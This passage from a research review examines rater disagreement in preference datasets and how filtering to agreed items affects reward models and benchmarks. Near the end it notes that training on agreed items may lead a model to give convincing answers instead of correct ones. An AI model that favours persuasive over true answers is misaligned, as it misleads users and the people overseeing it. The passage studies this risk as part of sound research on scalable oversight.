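| An answer contains errors or invented facts | 14% | 24% |

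Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than raters' mistakes. The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because all ten causes are features of the prompt or the answers. The researchers would have to assign a disagreement to one of them even if a rater had skimmed the text or clicked the wrong button. Answers probably also differ in length in many pairs on which raters agree. To show that length causes disagreement, the researchers would need to compare how often lengths differ in disputed pairs and in agreed pairs. They also agreed with each other only moderately when assigning causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

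Raters sometimes disagree because both answers are acceptable but they can choose only one. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 people in Malaysia judged answers to 107 prompts about local issues. Three of them judged each prompt, accepting or rejecting each of its three answers separately. On 79% of prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more people. People accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would give about 80%, so the result doesn't show that they agreed on which answers were acceptable. But it does suggest that a forced choice on such prompts often makes raters choose between two answers that many people would accept.

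Disputed pairs matter for training because a reward model may learn to favour one answer firmly when people are divided. The gap between the scores it gives the two answers shows how strongly it prefers one, and should be close to zero if people are evenly split. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined scores and tested it on 500 other pairs.

| Kind of pair | Average gap between scores |
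| --- | --- |
| No rater rejected the majority's choice | 1.57 |
| Raters strongly preferred opposite answers | 1.34 |
| All disputed pairs | 1.22 |
| Most raters called a tie | 0.86 |

They describe the gaps on disputed pairs as similar to those on agreed pairs, and say that training on each rater's label separately did not solve the problem. For this model, "similar" is a little strong, because 1.22 is about halfway between the agreed pairs and the ties. Some gap is also appropriate when most raters prefer the same answer. The 1.34 is more worrying because, where raters held strong and opposite views, the model scored one answer above the other by almost as much as when nobody objected. Zhang and colleagues found that a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer was better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones.

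### Experts and crowdworkers

MultiPref can be used to compare two rater pools on the same items. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it has 10,461 pairs and 227 raters, and its experts have graduate degrees in the relevant field. MultiPref's creators assumed that raters within each group do not vary. Jha, an independent researcher, tested this assumption in a preprint and found that the two experts who labeled each pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. That includes cases in which only one of them called a tie, and about 26% of all labels are ties, so the experts chose opposite winners less often than that.

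Each pool had only two raters, so Jha avoided needing a rule for split pools by looking only at the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The pools still gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 pairs.

If those pairs have a right answer, one pool's unanimous label is wrong on each of the 265. Each pair has two unanimous labels, so at least 265 of 5,770, or 4.6%, are wrong. The true share could be much higher, because this count leaves out pairs on which both pools made the same mistake. If the better answer is a matter of taste, neither pool is wrong, and the 9.2% is how often switching pools reverses a unanimous label.

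The denominator matters here too. The same 265 pairs are 2.5% of the whole dataset. Jha also reports a rate of 2.5% when he treats every split within a pool as a tie, but the rate is 29.8% under another rule for splits.

Accidental agreement may explain much of the 9.2%. Suppose that some pairs are settled, meaning all four raters agree on them, and that on the rest each rater chooses at random, calling a tie 26% of the time and choosing each answer 37% of the time. For two experts to disagree on 50.1% of pairs, about 24% of pairs must be settled. Both pools would then be unanimous on 33% of pairs, and they would name opposite winners on 8.5% of those by chance. The fit is imperfect, since the real pools were both unanimous on only 27.6% of pairs. But the model shows that reversals can occur at nearly this rate even if experts and crowdworkers have the same standards. A good test would be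 to form mixed teams of one expert and one crowdworker. If two mixed teams contradict each other as often as the original pools do, the difference in expertise isn't the cause.

The labels are no better if the reversals are accidents, because a developer who trains a reward model on one of those 265 pairs still teaches it a preference that another unanimous panel reversed.

Jha found a similar pattern in the MT-Bench data, where the benchmark's creators and the experts they recruited were each unanimous on the same 246 items. The two groups gave different labels on 30.5% of these items and named opposite winners on 8.5%. In both datasets, however, changing the pool of raters did not change the ranking of the six models, because individual reversals mostly cancelled out. Jha estimates that the order would change 28% of the time with six models and 86% with ten, whose scores would be closer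 together. A stable ranking is therefore weak evidence that the individual labels are right.

The choice of rater pool can also change how good a model appears as a judge. Three language models that Jha tested each agreed more often with the crowdworkers' majority than with the experts', by 4 to 7 percentage points. A report of how often a model agrees with people is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which people.

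### The same rater on similar prompts

People who compare answers also change their minds, as Abercrombie and colleagues' raters did on other tasks. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people preferred the same answer after three days in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They repeated 74% of their strong preferences and 59% of their slight ones. With so few comparisons, the 95% interval for the overall rate is about 57% to 78%, and the ten people may not be typical. Still, they agreed with their own earlier choices about as often as two different people agree with each other, according to many of the published rates in the table.

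Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people talked to language models and scored the answers from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, people scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The researchers used a program to find pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

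One person in PRISM scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, one person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to much the same request in different words.

The PRISM figures don't fit together well. The 683 pairs differed by 23.7 points on average. If only 136 of them (20%) differed by 15 points or more, those 136 would have to differ by nearly 60 points on average, but the 44 exact repeats among them differed by only 35. The paper also reports that the typical rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, which is hard to reconcile with 20% overall unless a few consistent people supplied most of the pairs. The true rate of inconsistency in PRISM may therefore be well above 20%.

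Some of the changes may also be justified. As *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) explains, people in PRISM scored several candidate answers to the same prompt. A plain greeting may deserve a higher score beside three poor replies than beside three better ones. Ghafouri and colleagues instead classify 25 of the 44 exact repeats, including the greeting, as cases in which the rater had no real preference.

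The PluriHarms total includes prompts that differ meaningfully, so some of those 240 differences may be justified. On prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 29% of scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. This is clearer evidence of inconsistency, but it comes from only three pairs of prompts, which about 100 people rated.

Inconsistent raters also tended to see less harm. Raters in the more consistent half gave scores about 13 points higher on average, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the labels. But a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the limits of the scale could explain part of the relationship. In that case, removing inconsistent raters could leave too many who rate nearly everything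 as harmful.

Liu and colleagues recommend repeating some items to check whether raters are paying attention, because comparing raters with themselves avoids differences in taste. This assumes that a careful rater will nearly always repeat a choice. The 59% figure for slight preferences suggests that the assumption fails on close pairs, where a dataset builder could mistake indecision for carelessness. Repeating items on which the rater expressed a strong preference would be safer.

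### What datasets leave out

Many preference datasets can't support any of these checks because each pair has only one rater. The researchers behind the 2020 summaries usually collected one label per comparison so that they could label more comparisons, and measured agreement on a shared pool that made up 10% to 20% of each rater's work. In PRISM, only one participant rates each conversation, so nobody can measure agreement between people. *MER 2026* gives participants 574 pairs with majority labels and 2,096 with a single rater's choice.

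Some datasets contain only combined ratings. Jha had to leave out HelpSteer2 because its release contained average scores and no rater identities. Zhang and colleagues have released individual labels for it, but comparing pools of raters also requires knowing which kind of rater gave each label. In the Community Alignment dataset, people mark only the best of four answers, so the order of the other three is unknown.

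Few public datasets remain for studying disagreement. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four that have several labels per comparison: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. The votes in PersonalLLM come from reward models (*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, 2025), so only the other three show how people disagree.

Information about raters' working conditions is even harder to find. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that public data often include timestamps but seldom record breaks, workload or what a rater had read beforehand. They suggest that raters who spend long periods on distressing material may come to prefer a different kind of answer. If many raters shifted in the same direction, agreement rates would not reveal it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose ways to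 test for such shifts but have not yet shown that they happen.

### Questions to ask of a published rate

- Whose labels does the rate compare? Two people from the same pool may share habits, while a low rate between an expert and a crowdworker may reflect either one's mistakes.
- Could raters call a tie, and how did the builder count ties? A useful report gives the share of matching winners, opposite winners and ties separately.
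- How much agreement would chance produce, given how often the raters used each label?
- How different were the answers? If a strong model wrote one answer in each pair and a weak model the other, the rate says little about closer comparisons.
- Did the builder calculate the rate before or after removing labels and pairs? If after, what was the raw rate, and how many pairs did the filter remove?
- How many pairs and people does the rate come from? A rate of 70% on 100 pairs is uncertain by about 9 points either way, and by more if a few people supplied most of the labels.
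- How often do raters repeat their own choices, and after how long?
- Can other researchers see each person's labels, with a consistent rater ID and a note of which pool the person came from?
- Has anyone checked a random sample of the agreed labels against evidence other than another vote?

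## Training and testing models on the agreed items only

Dataset builders who drop disputed items usually want cleaner labels for testing or training a model. The case for using only agreed items is stronger for testing, because a wrong label in a test set marks a right answer as a mistake and no later step corrects it. In training, a model can often learn the right pattern from thousands of examples even if their labels are only mostly right.

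### What a filtered test set measures

Dropping disputed items from a test set can raise a model's score even though the model stays the same. Jamison and Gurevych (2015), in *Noise or additional information?*, tested a program on the 800 entailment items for which Snow and colleagues had collected ten labels each. The program scored 0.51 overall, 0.83 on the 207 items with the most agreement, and 0.33 on the 230 with the least, where 1 is a perfect score.

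Filtering can also change which of two models looks better. Suppose 80% of yes-or-no items are easy and 20% are hard, and every item has a right answer. A single rater is always right on easy items and right 60% of the time on hard ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right on easy items | 98% | 96% |
| Right on hard items | 60% | 80% |
| Score on all items, with correct labels | 90.4% | 92.8% |
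| Score on agreed items, with enough raters to exclude nearly all hard ones | about 98% | about 96% |
| Score on all items, with one rater's label each | 88.8% | 88.0% |

Model B is better, but it scores lower on the agreed items because its advantage is on the hard ones. Keeping the hard items with one label each doesn't help, since those labels are too poor to show the difference. The builder needs better labels for the hard items, for example from experts or from checks against outside evidence.

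In their 2009 paper on the guessing model, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman argue that benchmark builders should leave out items whose correct label nobody can determine, and can add them once the theory behind the labels improves. This is reasonable if the builders also report how many items they left out. Releasing those items as a separate set would let other people relabel them.

### Differences that arise by chance

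Some hard items remain in the agreed subset because raters guessed alike, and they can make one of two equally good models look better. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculate how large this effect can be for 900 agreed items, of which up to 125 may be coin flips. They assume that both models do equally well on the easy items and have an even chance of matching the label on each coin-flip item. On a coin-flip item, model A alone matches with probability 1/4, model B alone matches with probability 1/4, and otherwise the gap between them stays the same. Over R such items, the gap has an average of zero and a standard deviation of

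√(R / 2),

which is about 7.9 answers when R is 125.

Their 95% limit is about 4.5 standard deviations, or 35 answers, which is 3.9% of the test set. It is very cautious because it comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution. They mention that two standard deviations are enough when there are many coin-flip items. With 125 such items, a more realistic limit is 16 answers, or 1.8% of the test set.

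The effect shrinks as the test set grows. With the same noise rate and ten times as many items, the limit falls from 1.8% to about 0.6%. It can still matter when models have similar scores. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman mention eight programs for labelling parts of speech that scored between 97.10% and 97.33% on a test set of about 130,000 words. If 5% of those labels were coin flips, two equally good programs could differ by about 0.09 percentage points, which is more than the average gap between programs with adjacent scores.

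Researchers who have both models' answers to every item can allow for this without knowing the noise rate. A paired significance test, such as McNemar's, compares the number of items that only the first model got right with the number that only the second got right. Coin-flip items add about equally to both numbers, so the test treats their effect as chance. The noise rate is more useful to readers who have only two published scores.

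### Labels that raters use too often

A significance test doesn't protect against a model that has learned the raters' habits, because such a model will match their wrong labels more often than chance. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, studied this with 3,000 simulated items, each with a known correct label (one of five) and one feature that helped to predict it. They corrupted the labels to imitate a rater's mistakes, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items with the corrupted labels, and tested it on the other 1,000. They scored each test separately against the corrupted labels and the true ones.

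Random mistakes made the network appear less accurate than it was, because it could not learn a pattern from them and often gave the right answer where the test label was wrong. When the simulated rater over-used the rarest label, the network could learn to do the same. At low levels of agreement, it then matched some wrong test labels, which made its measured accuracy too high.

The level of agreement below which measured accuracy was too high depended on how well the feature predicted the true label. If the relationship was very strong, measured accuracy was too high only when kappa was below about 0.55. If it was moderate or strong, accuracy was too high even at kappa values between 0.67 and 0.8, which researchers commonly tolerate. If it was weak, accuracy could be too high even when kappa was above 0.8.

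Reidsma and Carletta did not filter their data by agreement. Filtering helps if raters over-use a label independently of each other. Suppose each rater labels a random 30% of harmless comments "abusive". Among the harmless comments on which two raters agree, 16% have the wrong label, and with three raters the share falls to 7%.

Keeping only the agreed items does not remove labeling errors if the same feature misleads every rater. Suppose 200 of 1,000 comments contain swearing, and half of those are harmless. Two raters flag all 200 and label everything else correctly, so they agree on all 1,000 comments. Measured against their labels, a model that also flags all 200 will score 100% despite being right on only 90% of the comments, while a model that labels every comment correctly will score 90%.

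Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for patterns by testing whether one rater's label predicts the other's on the items where they disagreed. If it does, the disagreement isn't random. This check needs at least three labels, because with only two, one rater's label in a disagreement always determines the other's. It also needs the disputed items, which gives builders another reason to keep them. It can't detect a habit that both raters share completely.

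### Early experiments with filtered training data

Jamison and Gurevych tested whether training on agreed items helps on five language tasks. They calculated a version of Krippendorff's alpha, which has a maximum of 1, for each item. They then removed items below a threshold from the training data but not from the test data. They tried two thresholds for each task, a milder one between −0.2 and 0.2 and a stricter one between 0.3 and 0.5. On the entailment task, the milder threshold removed roughly the items on which ten raters split 5–5 or 6–4.

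| Task | No filter | Mild filter | Strict filter | Every vote kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias in 1,041 sentences from political blogs | 0.236 | 0.231 | 0.140 | 0.223 |
| Whether a program has removed a word's ending correctly, 6,679 word pairs | 0.797 | 0.796 | not tested | 0.766 |
| Entailment, 800 items | 0.513 | 0.543 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| Parts of speech, 14,439 words from tweets | 0.790 | 0.810 | 0.771 | 0.789 |
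| Sadness of 100 headlines | 0.446 | 0.453 | 0.326 | 0.450 |

The scores for political bias and sadness are correlations with the raters' average, and the others are F1 scores. The mild filter improved the overall score on three tasks by 0.007 to 0.030. Jamison and Gurevych count political bias as a fourth improvement because the correlation on its most disputed sentences rose from 0.144 to 0.210, although the overall score fell slightly. Where they had several thresholds to choose from, they picked the mild one that worked best on disputed items in a development set, so the largest gains were, unsurprisingly, on such items. The largest gain, from 0.115 to 0.265, was on 20 headlines, too few to measure a correlation accurately.

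The strict filter made results worse on all four tasks where it was tried. It left only 207 of the 800 entailment items and 49 of the 100 headlines, and the paper attributes the worse results to the lack of training data. A comparison with random subsets of the same size would have shown how much the cleaner labels helped and how much the smaller training set hurt.

In *Difficult Cases*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2014) used many more raters on a single task. Twenty students read ten texts and decided whether each new word was related in meaning to an earlier one. The students' kappa was only 0.45. The researchers called a word easy if at most two or three students dissented (54% of words), very hard if the vote was between 9–11 and 11–9 (8%), and hard otherwise (38%). They trained a simple classifier on different mixtures of these words and repeated the experiment on 25 random splits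 of the data.

| Training words | Accuracy on easy words | Accuracy on hard words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 78.1% | 64.3% |
| Easy and a weighted sample of 100 hard | 77.9% | 64.5% |
| Easy and hard | 76.4% | 65.4% |
| Easy, hard and very hard | 76.1% | 65.0% |
| Hard | 62.0% | 62.6% |

Adding hard words to the training data lowered accuracy on easy words by 1.7 points and raised it on hard words by 1.1. Both changes were statistically significant in the researchers' tests, but the 25 splits reuse the same words, so these tests probably understate the uncertainty. The classifier trained only on hard words labeled every word unrelated in 24 of the 25 runs, so its scores, in the bottom row, are close to those for always giving that answer. On hard words, even the best classifier scored less than 3 points higher than this one, so none of them learned much about hard words.

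The paper also explains how training on hard words hurt the classifier. The classifier used two measures of how closely words are related, one based on newspaper text and one on a dictionary. The dictionary measure linked "deck", as in an observation deck, to "buy", because "deck" can mean a packet of illegal drugs and "buy" can mean to bribe. Most students saw no connection. Training on cases like this led the classifier to give the dictionary measure less weight, so it missed pairs that only that measure linked, such as "stall" and "market". The share of easy related words it found fell from 53% to 42%, though it also raised fewer false alarms.

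### How hard training items can spoil easy predictions

Beigman and Beigman Klebanov had predicted this effect in theory in *Learning with Annotation Noise* (2009). They study programs that separate two labels with a straight boundary and ask how many easy test items such a program could get wrong because of hard training items.

Suppose 10,000 training items include 1,500 hard ones with coin-flip labels. If the hard items are scattered evenly, their errors mostly cancel out, but in the worst case they lie in a narrow band near the correct boundary, with a few easy items among them. One label may by chance outnumber the other in the band by up to about 77, which is two standard deviations. A program that minimizes its total errors can then lower that total by moving the boundary to the far side of the band, as long as the move misclassifies fewer than 77 easy items, or about 1% of all the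 easy items.

The surplus grows only with the square root of the number of items, so a dataset 100 times larger would reduce the worst case to about 0.1%. But minimizing total errors exactly takes too much computation on large datasets, so programs use approximations. One of these is the voted perceptron, which shifts its boundary after each mistake. The two researchers show that with this method the damage can remain a constant share of the easy items however large the dataset is. Their proof simplifies how the boundary moves and assumes that the hard items all lie far to one side. In *Difficult Cases* they call that arrangement arguably unlikely, and the hard words in their own data did not follow it.

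The damage therefore depends on where the hard items lie as well as how many there are. We can't infer from these results how much hard items harm modern neural networks, because those networks are not limited to straight boundaries.

### Unanimous pairs or single labels

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the large language models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Three raters compared each pair of replies and voted for the more engaging one. The researchers trained reward models on three versions of the data: only the unanimous pairs, every pair with all three votes, and every pair with one vote chosen at random. They also trained two types of reward model, one that scores each reply separately and one that reads both replies and picks one.

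The table gives the share of labels that each model matched when tested on one random vote for each pair and when tested on unanimous pairs only.

| Training data | Separate scores: random votes | Separate scores: unanimous | Both replies: random votes | Both replies: unanimous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None of these data | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
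| All three votes | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random vote | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

Training improved the models by 4 to 6 points on the unanimous test pairs, with little difference between versions of the training data. Models trained on one random vote per pair did about as well as models trained on unanimous pairs. Collecting one vote per pair costs a third as much as finding out which pairs are unanimous, so the same budget could label three times as many pairs, though the experiment did not test training on that larger set.

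The choice of test set mattered more. Nie and colleagues conclude that single labels are too noisy to show whether training has helped. This fits the models that score replies separately, two of which did not improve on the random votes. It is less true of the models that read both replies, which improved by 1.5 to 2.4 points.

Noise explains only part of the difference between the test sets. If the untrained models did no better than chance on pairs where the raters split, their scores imply that about 53% of pairs were unanimous. A 4-point gain on the unanimous pairs should then add about 2 points to the score on random votes. All six trained models gained less than this calculation predicts, so training may have made them slightly worse on the split pairs. The paper gives no margins of error, so the gaps could also be luck.

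Nie and colleagues warn that engagement is subjective and that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement. They were stricter when training the models to generate images during a chat, keeping only examples on which reviewers agreed that an image was appropriate and that the instructions for drawing it fitted the conversation.

### Weighting items and keeping every vote

Instead of dropping disputed items, a builder can give them less weight or train on all the votes, which researchers call soft labels. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the first of two answers, and the model gives that answer a probability p of being preferred. The usual training loss, averaged over the votes, is

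−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p is 0.7. If the builder uses only the majority label, the loss is −log p, which keeps falling as p approaches 1. A model trained on the votes can therefore learn how divided people are, while a model trained on majority labels learns to be certain.

Using one random vote per item gives the same loss on average as using all the votes. If 70% of raters favour the first answer, for example, a random vote has a 70% chance of favouring it. The loss from single votes is noisier, but the noise largely averages out over many similar items. This may be why the two versions produced similar models in *CharacterFlywheel*.

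In their 2015 experiments, Jamison and Gurevych found no systematic benefit from keeping every vote. They copied each item once for every label it had received and weighted the copies by the number of votes, which lowered the score on the entailment items from 0.513 to 0.499. On three of the tasks, they also tried a milder version that kept the majority label but gave less weight to disputed items. It raised the overall score by less than 0.01 on word endings and parts of speech and lowered it by 0.02 on entailment. But they scored the programs against majority votes, averages or existing reference labels. None of those scores measures how well a program predicts the way people divide, which is the main thing it could learn from the extra votes.

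Yang and colleagues got better results when they weighted sentences from medical summaries by a comparison with experts than when they weighted them by agreement. Weighting by agreement also gives misleading items as much influence as easy ones.

When a project's budget is limited and its raters' mistakes are mostly random, it will usually do better to label each training item once and collect repeated labels for the test set. A project that wants its reward model to recognize divided opinion should also train on the pairs that raters disagreed on, because those are the examples the model needs.

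### From the agreed part of a task to the rest

Developers increasingly want to train models on tasks where people can't reliably judge the answers, a problem called scalable oversight. One idea, called easy-to-hard generalization, is to train on the part people can judge and hope that the model also does well on the rest. Agreement between raters might identify that part without an answer key, but the approach works only if the agreed labels are right and the training carries over to the rest.

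Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested whether training on easy items carries over to hard ones, using questions on school science, university science, general knowledge and arithmetic. They defined "easy" in seven ways: school grade, an expert's rating, the thinking skill required, question length, answer length, number of reasoning steps, and how well smaller models learned the item. They mention disagreement between people of similar expertise as one sign of difficulty, but do not use it in any of their measures.

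They compare three scores on hard test questions, from a model with no training examples, a model given easy examples and a model given hard ones. Their main measure is

(easy − none) / (hard − none).

If a model scores 50% with no examples, 58% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, easy examples recover 80% of the benefit of hard ones. For Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, they usually recovered between 70% and 100%, often with only eight or ten examples in the prompt. Hase and colleagues conclude that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, rather than teaching it new skills. They could not rule out that the model had seen some test questions during its original training.

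Easy examples can be better to train on than hard ones if their labels are cleaner. When 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, training on easy questions gave better results on hard questions. This supports filtering by agreement if the filter halves the error rate. But easy examples helped less as the gap in difficulty grew. For university questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the benefit and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

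*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used competition maths problems rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty and counted levels 1 to 3 as easy. Sun and colleagues trained a reward model on the easy problems to judge whether solutions, and the steps in them, were correct, then used it to choose among a language model's solutions to problems of every level. With 1,024 attempts per problem, this method solved 52.5% of the test problems. Choosing the most common of 256 answers from a model of the same size, also trained only on easy problems, solved 43% to 46%. The reward model seems to have carried over to harder problems, though part of the gain may come from the larger number of attempts. The paper assumes that human supervision on the easy problems is of high quality, and a builder without an answer key would have to check that.

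Later results are less encouraging. Kordi and colleagues used the answers of thousands of models to sort items from six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty. Training carried over less well as the gap between training and test difficulty grew, whether the training items were easier or harder than the test items. This may conflict less with the 2024 results than it appears to. School grade and question length are only weakly related to how hard a question is for models, so the "hard" questions in the earlier work may not have been much harder for the model than the "easy" ones.

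In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained on the two hardest of five difficulty levels did better at every level than models trained on the three easiest. If the labels on hard items are reliable, filtering by agreement could remove the most useful training data.

None of these four studies selected items by rater agreement. The older filtering experiments came closer by training models on agreed items and testing them on disputed ones. On entailment, where the reference labels did not come from the crowd's vote, the mild filter raised the score on disputed items from 0.33 to 0.36, which is still worse than guessing on a yes-or-no task. In *Difficult Cases*, training on easy words raised accuracy on hard words to less than 2 points above the bottom row of the table. These results are weak evidence that training on agreed items helps a model label disputed ones, although modern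 language models have learned far more before such training starts.

Training on agreed items may also teach a model to give convincing answers instead of right ones. When raters agree and are right, the right answer is also the one people find convincing, so training on those items can't determine which of the two the model will follow on harder ones. Misleading items push it towards the convincing answer. In the earlier example, where a quarter of unanimous labels came from misleading items, a model that always gave the convincing answer would match every label, while a model that was always right would match only three quarters of them.

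*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests methods that train on easy items and methods that use no human labels on datasets with features that are more noticeable than truth, with unbalanced labels, or with questions that have no right answer. Noticeable features harmed every method tested, unbalanced labels harmed some, and the methods were often overconfident on questions about values. The paper concludes that earlier results may have been too optimistic because they came from idealized datasets.

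Filtering by agreement can unbalance the labels. Suppose 20% of comments are abusive, and each of three raters recognizes 95% of harmless comments but only 70% of abusive ones. The raters will agree on 76% of the comments, and only 9% of the agreed labels will be "abusive". Filtering also tends to remove questions without a right answer, so the model has few examples from which to learn to recognize them.

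On some tasks, hardly any items may have dependable labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), five people labeled 48 training examples and 100 test examples for a task on which language models far outperform people. The paper describes their labels as perfectly consistent, but they were only 53.8% accurate on the training examples and 60% on the test examples. "Consistent" probably doesn't mean that all five gave the same answers, because one set of 48 answers can be 52.1% or 54.2% right, but not 53.8%. Across all five people, 129 right answers out of 240 would be 53.8%. If the task has two possible answers and the raters err independently, five people who are each 60% accurate will all agree on only 9% of items, and 12% of those agreed labels will be wrong.

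A direct test would use a hard task with a trustworthy answer key that the raters can't see. Researchers could train one model on the items that non-expert raters agree on, a second on the same number of random items with one rater's label each, and a third on those random items with correct labels. They would score all three against the key on the items the raters disputed and on the items they agreed about but got wrong. Scores on these last items would show whether a model had learned the task or the raters' mistakes.
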